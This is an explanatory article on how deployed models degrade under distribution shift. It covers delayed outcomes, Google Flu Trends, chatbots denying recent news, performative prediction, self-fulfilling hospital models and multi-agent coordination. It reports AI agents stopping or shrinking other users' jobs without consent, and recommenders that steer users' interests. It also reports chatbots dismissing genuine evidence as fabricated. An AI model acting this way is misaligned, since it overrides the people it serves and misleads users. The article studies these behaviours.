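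*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary model's new accuracy without assumptions that settle how outcomes now depend on inputs. The paper also offers a practical method for estimating that accuracy. On old cases with known outcomes, the method finds the confidence threshold below which the share of cases equals the model's error rate. The share of new cases below that threshold is the estimated new error rate. Across a range of image and text datasets, the method estimated accuracy two to four times more accurately than earlier methods. However, the estimate cannot change if the inputs stay the same.

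Newer monitors have the same limitation. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces CALD, a monitor for general models that make predictions from tables of data. CALD briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its original predictions on new cases while staying correct on a few old ones. These goals conflict when the new cases are familiar but hardly conflict when they are very unfamiliar, so unusually easy retraining is a warning sign. On 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts and was much less prone to false alarms on harmless ones. But it uses only the inputs and the model's predictions from the new cases, so if the outcomes change while the inputs keep their distribution, it will raise the alarm no more often than it does on familiar cases.

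### How long outcomes take to reveal a decline

Collecting outcomes reveals changes that monitoring would otherwise miss, but it adds a delay. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the delay at several days for most card payments, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical predictions.

Suppose a model starts at 90% accuracy and loses half a point a month. Its operators check 1,000 outcomes from each month, and the outcomes arrive three months late. The sampling error of a monthly accuracy figure, meaning its standard deviation from chance alone, is

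$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.95 \text{ percentage points}$$

so the usual 95% threshold lies $1.96 \times 0.95 \approx 1.86$ points below the starting level.

| Month the cases come from | True fall in accuracy | Past the threshold? | Month the outcomes arrive | True fall by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | no | 4 | 2.0 points |
| 2 | 1.0 | no | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | no | 6 | 3.0 |
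| 4 | 2.0 | yes | 7 | 3.5 |

The operators can expect to see the decline in month 7, when accuracy is already down 3.5 points. If they checked 10,000 outcomes a month, the smallest decline they could detect would be about 0.6 points, and they would see it in month 5. If they instead got the outcomes after one month rather than three, they would also see it in month 5.

A sudden fall of 20 points is about 21 times the sampling error, so it shows in the first batch, though that batch still arrives three months late. It also causes more errors before anyone notices it. If the model makes 1,000 predictions a month, the sudden fall adds 800 errors by the end of month 4, while the slow decline adds 140 by the end of month 7.

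Slow declines are more dangerous when operators compare each month only with the one before. A monthly drop of half a point is well within the noise of such a comparison, so the model could fall from 90% to 72% in three years without any single month standing out. An occasional alarm would look like the false alarms that such tests produce anyway.

The example assumes that the starting accuracy is known exactly, that the decline is steady, and that the checked cases are independent and representative. It also assumes that the model doesn't influence the outcomes, because a prediction that made itself true would count as a success. The threshold calculation uses the expected fall in accuracy, but the chance of an alarm from month 4's data alone is only about 55%. An unlucky sample could set off the alarm sooner, and even a model whose accuracy had not fallen would drop below the line about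 one month in 40. A method that tested for a trend across months might detect the decline a month sooner.

In a simulation of a mental-health model, *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) found no detectable shift in the most important inputs as the model got worse. An alarm based on outcomes went off soon after the decline began if the outcomes arrived immediately, but not at all if they arrived a month late. The second result depends heavily on the simulation's length, because a month's delay took up 18 of its 20 steps.

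### Google Flu Trends

In the most famous case of a model that drifted, outcomes arrived within weeks, so late outcomes can't explain it. From 2008, Google Flu Trends used the frequency of 45 search queries to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. One to two weeks later, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its own figures, based on doctors' reports. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* recounts that the model missed the first wave of the H1N1 flu pandemic in 2009. Google then recalibrated it.

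The recalibrated model then overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. Its estimates were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season and more than double the CDC's in early 2013. It also put the peak of the 2012–13 season three weeks late.

People disagree about what caused the model's errors. Google had chosen its queries from 50 million candidates to fit 1,152 data points, so some probably matched flu seasons by coincidence. The developers had removed searches about high-school basketball, whose season is also in winter. Such coincidental matches help explain why the model missed a pandemic that began out of season, but it is less clear how they explain why it later overestimated flu.

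*Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance tools, reports a different explanation, which is that news about flu prompted more searches and the model couldn't separate flu from illnesses with similar symptoms. Heavy news coverage may well have increased the model's error in the 2012–13 season, but it is a poor explanation for two years of overestimates.

Google's own changes to its search engine may have mattered more. In June 2011 it began suggesting additional search terms, and by February 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could have increased flu-related searches even if flu had not increased. The timing fits, and searches for flu treatments rose and fell closely with the model's errors. But Google never published the 45 queries, so outsiders couldn't check whether these searches misled the model.

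The size of the errors is also in dispute. Kandula and Shaman (2019) point out in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* that critics compared Google's estimates with the CDC's final figures, which nobody had at the time. The CDC's provisional figures were wrong too. With 2012–13 left out, the mean squared error of Google's estimates was 2.5 times that of the provisional figures, a modest gap given that Google's arrived at least a week sooner. But in 2012–13, the model's worst season, it was 33 times as large, so the model still did badly that season by this comparison.

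Kandula and Shaman also tried a simple correction, which predicted each week's flu level from recent CDC figures and Google's estimates. It cut the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The shift couldn't be seen in the search data alone, but anyone who compared Google's estimates with the CDC's figures could therefore have seen it week after week. Yet Google didn't revise the model again until August 2013, and it closed the service in 2015.

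### A survey of 242 health outcomes

Famous failures don't show how common harmful shifts are, and neither does most medical research on machine learning, because it rarely tests models on patients seen after the ones they were trained on. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) found that none of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health had run this test. Researchers usually divide patients at random between training and testing, which mixes old and new cases and makes the models look better than they will be in use.

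Ji and colleagues came closer to a count. They used insurance claims from more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, to predict 242 outcomes three months ahead: 100 new diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 groups of procedures. For each outcome and year from 2015 to 2020, they trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then tested both on current patients. They counted an outcome as shifted in a given year if the newer model's AUROC was higher by more than 0.01 and the difference was statistically significant.

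Of 1,010 tasks, 98 (9.7%) had shifted, 62 of them in 2020, the pandemic year. Since there were only 242 outcomes, at least a quarter of the 2020 tasks had shifted, compared with fewer than 5% in earlier years. Some of the earlier shifts were only changes in how results were recorded. For example, when laboratories switched formulas for estimating kidney function, results moved from one code to another, and merging the codes solved the problem. For whole populations, then, yearly shifts large enough to matter were uncommon outside the pandemic.

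An average over all patients can hide a serious decline for a few. In 93.0% of tasks, the researchers found at least one group of patients for whom the older model was worse. The high figure is less surprising because they searched for such groups deliberately, but they confirmed each one on patients they had held back. The search could also use the outcome itself to define a group. For example, if doctors began screening for cancer at 45 instead of 50, the affected group might be patients aged 45 to 50 who turned out to have cancer, whom a hospital could not identify when it made the prediction.

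The study also shows that outcome data don't help much if operators make the wrong comparison. A common check is whether a model's score has fallen since last year. Ji and colleagues tried this, and it missed 61 of the 98 shifted tasks. In 2020, for instance, the share of patients who had a colonoscopy within three months fell from 1.2% to 0.8%. The 2019 model ranked patients better in 2020 than it had in 2019, so the check found nothing wrong, but a model trained on 2020 data did much better still. The operators were missing an improvement they could have had, which is different from a silent shift in the strict sense because the old model had not got worse.

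### Chatbots that deny recent events

On 3 January 2026, the correct answer to "Has the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president?" changed from no to yes, although the question could be the same word for word. For a language model with an earlier knowledge cutoff, this is a very pure concept shift.

Hours after the raid, Wired asked the free versions of several chatbots why it had happened. According to *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also rejected the premise and suggested that the user had probably seen misinformation. Claude first denied it too, but gave its knowledge cutoff of January 2025, ran a search and then summarised the morning's news correctly.

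Wired called the wrong answers expected behaviour for models with old training data. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disagrees. Two days later, CJR's researchers asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR concludes that the fault lay in deciding when to search. Searches cost money and slow down replies, so chatbots don't run one for every question. Perplexity's spokesperson said its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computing power on it.

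That explanation is convincing, and it exposes a weakness in the design. AI companies don't disclose how their systems decide when to search. If the decision depends on whether the model seems able to answer without searching, it will fail when a settled fact has just changed, because nothing in the model's training distinguishes that fact from the ones that still hold. The provider has better information. When thousands of people suddenly ask why Maduro was captured, an ordinary monitor could detect the change in inputs.

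A model can reject evidence that its information is out of date. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 but forgot to turn on its search tool. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model had training data only through 2024. Storyboard18 reports that when Karpathy showed it news articles and screenshots from 2025, the model replied that they were fabricated and pointed out supposed signs of AI manipulation. With search on, it accepted the date and apologised. Some doubt was reasonable, since screenshots can be faked. But people always use a model after its training data end, so it should have treated a later date as likely.

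Search doesn't fully solve the problem either. In September 2025 a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. A day later, Perplexity's account on the social network X described Kirk as "still alive", according to The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025). Grok, the chatbot built into X, also denied the death at first. Futurism reports that Grok then confirmed it, citing official statements, but by the next morning was denying it again and calling the reports satire. A knowledge cutoff can't explain that reversal, since Grok had already given the right answer.

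### Can a model flag its own uncertainty?

The limit on monitors also applies to a model's stated confidence, because that confidence is one of the model's outputs. Without new information, it can't fall specifically for the facts that have changed. Capable models may still be able to flag answers that might be wrong, as Claude did in its answer about Maduro.

A model can learn that certain kinds of fact go out of date. Suppose that 2% of the world's heads of government have changed since its training cutoff. If it gives 98% confidence to every name it learned, it is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which names are wrong. This general uncertainty is enough to justify a search whenever the answer matters. A developer could even require the model to look up any question about who holds an office today, however high its confidence.

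Recent tests of chatbots on the news give some support to the optimists. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a trial by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, using questions that contained false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them less often than search engines did, although the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. PulseAugur, summarising a study of commercial chatbots, says the best models correctly answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions about recent news. They did significantly worse when they had to write their own answers, and subtle false premises in the questions misled them.

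The British fact-checking charity Full Fact is more critical. From February 2026, it asked major chatbots about claims just before publishing its own fact-checks of those claims, and it recorded 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models it asked wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of a damaged aircraft window as real. Some chatbots gave the right answer days later, often citing Full Fact's article, while others kept repeating the mistake. Full Fact chose claims it already considered worth checking, so its count is weak evidence of how chatbots handle ordinary questions, but it shows they were still getting breaking news wrong well into 2026.

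These tests measure whether answers were right, which is only indirect evidence of whether the models were less confident when they were likely to be wrong. The tests also reward different habits. A chatbot could do very well on NPR's false stories by rejecting every surprising claim, but it would then have denied Maduro's capture. Accepting every premise would have produced the right answer about Maduro, but the chatbot would also have repeated the propaganda. A better test would mix real and invented surprises from the same week, run with search on and off, and compare each answer's stated confidence with whether it was correct.

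## Changes that AI systems cause themselves

The calculation of how long a slow decline stays hidden assumed that a model doesn't affect the outcomes it predicts, but many models do. If a bank predicts that a borrower will default and charges more interest as a result, the default becomes more likely. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to that road and it fills up. Changes like these are self-caused shifts, meaning that they come from the use of the model itself or of other AI systems.

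The pandemic was an outside shock, which made its effects easier to study than those of a shift that an AI system causes itself. Everyone knew roughly when the pandemic began, but a self-caused shift is harder to date because it grows as people start to act on a model's output, and companies seldom tell outsiders when they deploy a new model. Engineers in 2020 could also compare their data with records from before the pandemic, whereas a bank that scores every applicant has no unaffected current applicants to use for comparison. Some models regained accuracy as the pandemic eased, but conditions that an AI system has changed don't return to normal while the system stays in use. Google Flu Trends may be an early example of a self-caused shift, if Google's own search suggestions prompted some of the searches that distorted its estimates.

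### When a prediction changes its own outcome

Economists worried about this long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, recount that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose a pollster forecasts a candidate's share of the vote, and the actual share changes smoothly with the forecast. A forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so at least one forecast from 0% to 100% must equal the result it produces.

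Perdomo (2025) proves a more general result in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, which is that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions influence the data. But the accurate predictions are often undesirable. Morgenstern was therefore too pessimistic about accuracy, and the more serious problem is that a model can become accurate by changing the outcomes it predicts.

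Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the idea into machine learning in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. In the earlier formulas, the cases a model meets in use came from a distribution $Q$ that had nothing to do with the model. Now let $\theta$ stand for the model's settings and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that results from deploying it. The expected loss in use is

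$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

where $z$ is a case with its outcome. The settings appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the data. A model is at a stable point if it is the best model for the data it produces:

$$\theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Engineers who collected data while such a model was in use, and then retrained on them, would get the same model back.

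The simplest case has only one number. Suppose a shop predicts how many jars of sauce it will sell each day, and displays the sauce more prominently when the prediction is higher. Average sales are $10 + e\theta$, where $\theta$ is the prediction and $e$ measures how strongly it affects sales. If the shop trains the model to minimise squared error, the best prediction for any set of data is the average, so each round of retraining gives

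$$\theta_{t+1} = 10 + e\,\theta_t$$

With $e = 0.5$ and a first prediction of 0, the rounds go as follows.

| Round | Prediction | Average sales while it is in use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| Limit | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The final model looks unbiased because it predicts 20 sales and the shop sells 20, but it has doubled the sales it was meant to predict. The extra sales are good for the shop, but the same arithmetic would apply to a bank that predicts loan defaults per thousand customers and raises interest rates as the prediction rises.

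Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by $e$, so the predictions settle if $e$ is between −1 and 1. With $e = 1.2$, the predictions run 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keep growing. A negative $e$ describes self-defeating predictions, like those of the app that fills a clear road. With $e = -1$, the predictions alternate between 0 and 10 forever.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

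$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the settings change by one unit, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or settings change. For the squared error in the shop, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the condition is $|e| < 1$. If the condition fails, or the loss lacks the required curvature or smoothness, retraining may never settle. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes that dropping any of the assumptions removes the guarantee. Large neural networks don't have a loss of the required shape, so we can't use the theorem to predict whether retraining them would settle.

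Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank, using 18,357 real borrower records. The simulated applicants could change three of ten facts about themselves, such as how many credit lines they had open, to lower their predicted risk without affecting whether they would repay. The retrained model settled within a few rounds when these changes were hard to make, but never settled when they were easy enough.

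Retraining on fresh data was the usual fix in 2020. It worked for Instacart because shelves emptied regardless of what the model predicted, so newer data made the model more accurate. In the shop, newer data also reflect more of the model's own influence on sales. If the engineers had stopped after the first retraining, the model would have stayed wrong by 5 jars a day, and anyone comparing predictions with sales could have noticed. Further retraining removes the error by pushing sales from 15 to 20 jars a day.

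### Accuracy through influence

A stable model isn't always the one with the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin example, which we can adapt to a shop with two equally common kinds of customer. When the model predicts a 50% chance of buying for everyone, 70% of the first kind and 30% of the second buy. Each 10 points added to the prediction for the first kind raises their actual chance of buying by 2.5 points, and each 10 points subtracted from the prediction for the second kind lowers theirs by the same amount.

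Retraining leads the model to predict 76.7% for the first kind of customer, which is exactly right and gives a Brier score of 0.179. If the model predicts 90% instead, only 80% of these customers buy, so it is overconfident by 10 points, but its Brier score improves to 0.170. The exaggerated prediction makes customers more uniform and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering the loss this way "steering", as opposed to "learning", which means fitting the data as they are.

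Ordinary retraining would not find the exaggerated model, because it treats each batch of data as fixed. A procedure that tries several models in use and keeps the ones with the best results might find it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when this happens in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. They point out that such changes can be good, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

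In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, "cooperate" and "defect". Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now to improve its future conditions, which the training was meant to rule out. Another test applied the same idea to prediction, where a deliberately bad guess about one quantity made another easier to predict later.

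Ordinary training methods passed both tests almost every time, but population-based training often failed. This method trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happens to cooperate gets better conditions later, so it scores well when the learners are compared and is copied. Selection therefore favors cooperation even if no learner plans it or deliberately seeks reward. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent comparisons. Q-learning, another common method, failed in three of five runs even without selection among learners, because the agent's current action was correlated with its previous one and the method did not separate their effects.

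The researchers then simulated a news service. A small neural network recommended articles, and users grew more interested in whatever topic it showed them. Users who liked what they saw came back more often, and others gradually left. Across 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The audience usually shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

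The extra influence appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Below that level, population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit this kind of influence. If that holds outside the simulation, greater capability would make this problem worse, though people usually hope it will make systems more robust. But the researchers programmed articles to change the simulated readers' interests, so the results aren't evidence of how easily real readers change.

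One remedy is to keep moving each learner to a different copy of its environment, so that another learner benefits from any influence the first one had. In the simple tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in some settings with small populations and frequent comparisons. It did not work well for the news service.

### Hospital models and the records they change

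A hospital model can spoil its own training data by helping patients, even if it has no incentive to do so. Suppose that 40% of patients with a certain blood result die without extra treatment, and that the treatment halves the risk. The hospital gives it to anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. The first model predicts 40%, so these patients get the treatment and 20% die. A model retrained on the new records predicts 20%, so the hospital stops the extra treatment and deaths go back up to 40%. The hospital switches again with each retraining. Both models fit their data accurately, but the records do not show that fewer patients died because the hospital acted on the first model's prediction.

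Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes a simulation of such effects by Vaid and colleagues, published in 2023. They used 130,000 intensive care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston, with models that predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three situations:

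| What the hospital does | Simulated effect |
|---|---|
| Uses a model of death, then retrains it once | It loses 9–39% of its specificity |
| Uses a kidney model, then builds a new model of death | The new model loses 8–15% of its specificity |
| Uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1–28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, so lower specificity means more false alarms. The second row shows why a hospital can't protect itself by checking each model separately. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the kidney model changes the records on which another team will later train a model to predict death.

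These losses are simulated, and their size depends on assumptions about how often doctors act on a prediction and how much good that does. The ranges are wide, and a hospital whose doctors ignored the model would see no such loss. Vaid and colleagues recommend recording which patients' care a prediction influenced, because most remedies need that information. Girish Nadkarni, one of the senior authors, warned against concluding that predictive models are unreliable and compared them to other medical tools that need regular maintenance. That is fair for a hospital that keeps such records, but for one that doesn't, maintaining the model by retraining it repeats the step that caused the loss in the first situation.

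In Vaid's simulation, success made models look worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes the opposite problem, in which a model looks better because it does harm. In its example, a hospital wants to spare end-stage cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy when they have little time left, so it treats only those who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours generally die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to it, so the hospital is withholding treatment from the patients it would have helped most.

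To see what happens to the model's score, suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, half have fast-growing ones, and the hospital used to treat everyone.

| | Everyone treated | Treatment guided by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival overall | 50% | 40% |
| Model's AUROC, counting ties as half | 0.60 | 0.71 |

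One patient in ten would otherwise have lived for six months but dies sooner. The AUROC rises because the groups are now further apart and easier to rank.

Calibration gives a warning at first. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, then either it changed no treatment decisions or it changed them only where treatment makes no difference. A hospital could therefore treat a loss of calibration as a sign that the model has had some effect on patients, good or bad. But if the hospital retrains the model, the model will predict 20% survival, the hospital will keep withholding the treatment, and the model will be perfectly calibrated for as long as that policy lasts.

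A falling AUROC can likewise be good news. If doctors act on a model's warnings and prevent many heart attacks, the patients it ranked highest will no longer have heart attacks much more often than the others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest reinterpreting the poor result from an outside test of Epic's original sepsis model in this way. Prompt treatment after an alert might have prevented some sepsis, and the test would then have counted correct warnings as false alarms. We can't tell from the test score alone how much this lowered it.

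The paper's proofs cover a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a previous policy that treated either everyone or no one. In that setting, its numerical experiments produced harmful self-fulfilling models even when treatment effects were not extreme. The experiments don't measure how many hospitals use such a model.

### Cover letters that no longer identify good workers

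Other people's AI systems can also change what a model's inputs mean. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers send a short proposal with a price. Tailoring a proposal to a job used to take time, and capable workers found that effort more worthwhile than others did. Employers could therefore learn something about a worker from a tailored proposal, even if the text contained little information.

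The researchers used a language model to score how closely each proposal for a coding job matched the job's description, and used click data to measure how long workers spent on their applications. Before language models became common, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a $26 price cut, a substantial advantage when most prices were between $30 and $250. Tailored proposals also reflected more effort, which predicted that the worker would finish the job successfully.

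After workers widely adopted language models, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and these proposals no longer predicted whether a job would be completed successfully. The platform had introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and the more tailored proposals written with it took less effort on average.

For a model that ranks applicants by their letters, this is concept shift, because a well-tailored letter was good evidence of ability in 2021 and poor evidence a few years later. The new letters would resemble the ones the model had learned to rank highly, so they would not stand out as unusual. An employer also can't wait for things to return to normal, as a retailer could in 2020, because applicants have no reason to go back to writing every letter themselves.

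To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert built an economic model of the market before language models and then removed written proposals from it. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. The total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time on proposals. Employers gained slightly because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires. In the simulation, proposals carry no information and nothing else changes. In the real market, workers' productivity and the jobs that employers post have also changed, so the losses could be larger or smaller.

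### Many agents sharing one resource

AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with software tools, increasingly meet other people's agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied what happens when agents compete for something scarce. The researchers built 77 scenarios and ran them with up to five recent models, comparing a single coordinator that served every user with a separate agent for each user. They chose requests that current models can handle individually, so that any difference would come from coordination.

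In 25 of the scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers each had jobs to run overnight on a shared computing budget too small for all the jobs. The score was the value of the completed jobs as a share of the highest achievable value.

| Model | One coordinator | Separate agents that can send messages | Separate agents that cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

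Larger teams often stalled. When the team grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so judging a group of agents by its total output could reward this behavior.

In another set of scenarios, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, separate GPT-5.6-sol agents succeeded 93% of the time and the coordinator 97%. When the facts arrived across several calls, the separate agents' success rate fell to 57%, but the coordinator's fell only to 93%. Missing information doesn't explain all such failures, since some agent had every relevant fact by the end for 80% of the patients whom Opus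 5's agents failed to book when the facts were scattered. Direct messages didn't reliably help either. Across the clinic scenarios run both with and without them, Opus 5 agents succeeded 70% of the time with messages and 81% without, although they could still share notes on patients.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives another reason why groups do badly, which is that similar agents tend to choose alike. In its experiment, each group of nine agents saw a shared record and could complete up to eight jobs. Groups using a model called Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Across all groups, agents requested the most popular option almost as often with different numbers as with the same number. The different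 numbers helped by spreading choices more evenly within each group. They did not help groups using a model called Haiku, whose agents all chose the same option in every condition.

Neither study followed a shift over time, but both are relevant to what a test of one agent covers. A developer who tests one assistant in isolation measures its loss in a world where nobody else has one. As more people adopt assistants, the conditions each assistant operates in change, even if no company retrains its model.

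### Are the effects small or easy to correct?

Many of these effects may be too weak to matter. If $e$ were 0.05 in the shop, retraining would settle at about 10.5 jars instead of 10. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) simulated effects of different strengths and found that, when a model's influence was weak, ordinary training was about as accurate as a method that accounts for that influence. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, for suitable losses, stable models are close to the most accurate ones if the data respond only weakly to the model.

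Some strong effects have known remedies. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic agents firmer instructions, such as to book the patient before ending a call, the success rate of Opus 5's separate agents rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) considers models that predict what would happen if nobody used a model. Under the paper's assumptions, correctly adjusted retraining leaves such a model roughly unchanged, so in the shop it would keep predicting 10.

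These are good reasons not to assume the worst about every deployed model, but most of the reassurance concerns accuracy, which is a poor guide to harm when a model influences the outcomes it predicts. In the *PAC Learnability* simulations with the strongest effects, the corrected method reached accuracies of up to 100% by predicting outcomes that its own predictions would bring about. Such a method would also be very accurate for the cancer patients, even if its predictions harmed them. Averages can also hide large effects. In the cover-letter simulation, total benefit fell by 1%, while hiring of the most able workers fell by 19%.

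The strength of an effect depends on how many people see a prediction and how much they trust it, so it can vary even within the same task. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) proposes measuring it in navigation apps by the share of drivers who changed their route because of a prediction. That share would probably rise if the predictions improved, so an effect that was negligible for a mediocre system could become important for a better one.

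An operator can estimate the strength of the effect, $e$, directly by varying the predictions. In the shop, predictions of 0 and 10 led to sales of 10 and 15, so $e$ is $(15-10)/(10-0) = 0.5$ if nothing else changed between the two rounds. Leaving a random 5% of shops without the model would be safer. Their sales would stay at 10 while the others' rose to 20, which would reveal the model's effect on sales even though the retrained model appears unbiased.

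Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, work out how much data such an experiment needs if the predictions are yes or no and the experimenter assigns them at random. Let $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ be the chances of the outcome after each prediction, and let $m$ be the average of the two. At the usual 5% significance level, the paper's estimate of the minimum number of cases in each group comes to

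$$N = 3.841 \times \frac{2m(1-m)}{(\alpha_1-\alpha_0)^2}$$

If a prediction of default raises the default rate from 10% to 20%, this gives 98 cases per group, or about 7,200 if the rate rises only to 11%. With exactly $N$ cases, the expected difference only just reaches the threshold for significance, so the experiment has about an even chance of detecting it. An 80% chance takes roughly twice as many cases. The method also assumes that the effect is the same for everyone. If a prediction helps some people and harms as many others, the averages could match and the experiment would detect no effect.

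Doctors can't ethically give random predictions about who will survive, so van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to some randomly chosen doctors or clinics and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the rest. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would show 40% survival with the model and 50% without it, regardless of any change in the AUROC. It would also provide the comparison group that a hospital loses when it gives a model to everyone at once.

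Trials like this work only if the model doesn't affect the people without it. A model at one clinic is unlikely to affect patients at another, but a job applicant who writes cover letters without a chatbot still competes with applicants who use one, and employers can't randomly assign access to chatbots. To study changes that spread through a whole market, researchers depend on detailed records from before the change, such as the proposals and click data that Freelancer.com had kept.

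## What graceful degradation means and how to test it

Models often lose some accuracy when conditions change, whether a pandemic or the models themselves caused the change. Graceful degradation means the loss is limited, gradual, signalled by the system and recoverable. A model can have any of these properties without the others, so no single score can show whether it degrades gracefully.

### Six measures

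The most obvious measure is the performance lost per unit of shift. If accuracy is $A_0$ in familiar conditions and $A_s$ after a shift of size $s$, the loss per unit is $(A_0 - A_s)/s$. The size could be the number of years since training, or the share of a face that a mask hides. Testing at several sizes shows whether the loss is gradual. Of two models that have each lost 15 points after ten years, one may have lost 1.5 points a year, while the other kept its full accuracy for nine years and lost all 15 points in the tenth. A pandemic and a software update can't be measured in the same unit, but we can still compare two models under the same shift.

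How gracefully a model degrades is separate from how accurate it remains. A model that falls from 95% to 80% accuracy when conditions shift loses 15 points, and one that falls from 85% to 78% loses only 7. The second degrades less, but the first is still more accurate after the shift. The losses help predict which model will be more accurate if conditions get worse. If each model keeps losing accuracy at its current rate, both will be about 76% accurate when the shift is a quarter larger, and the second will be more accurate beyond that.

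Calibration could change which model to choose. Suppose the first model's average confidence is still 95% after its accuracy has fallen to 80%, while the second model's average confidence drops to 78%. If staff check only low-confidence cases, they may catch more of the second model's mistakes.

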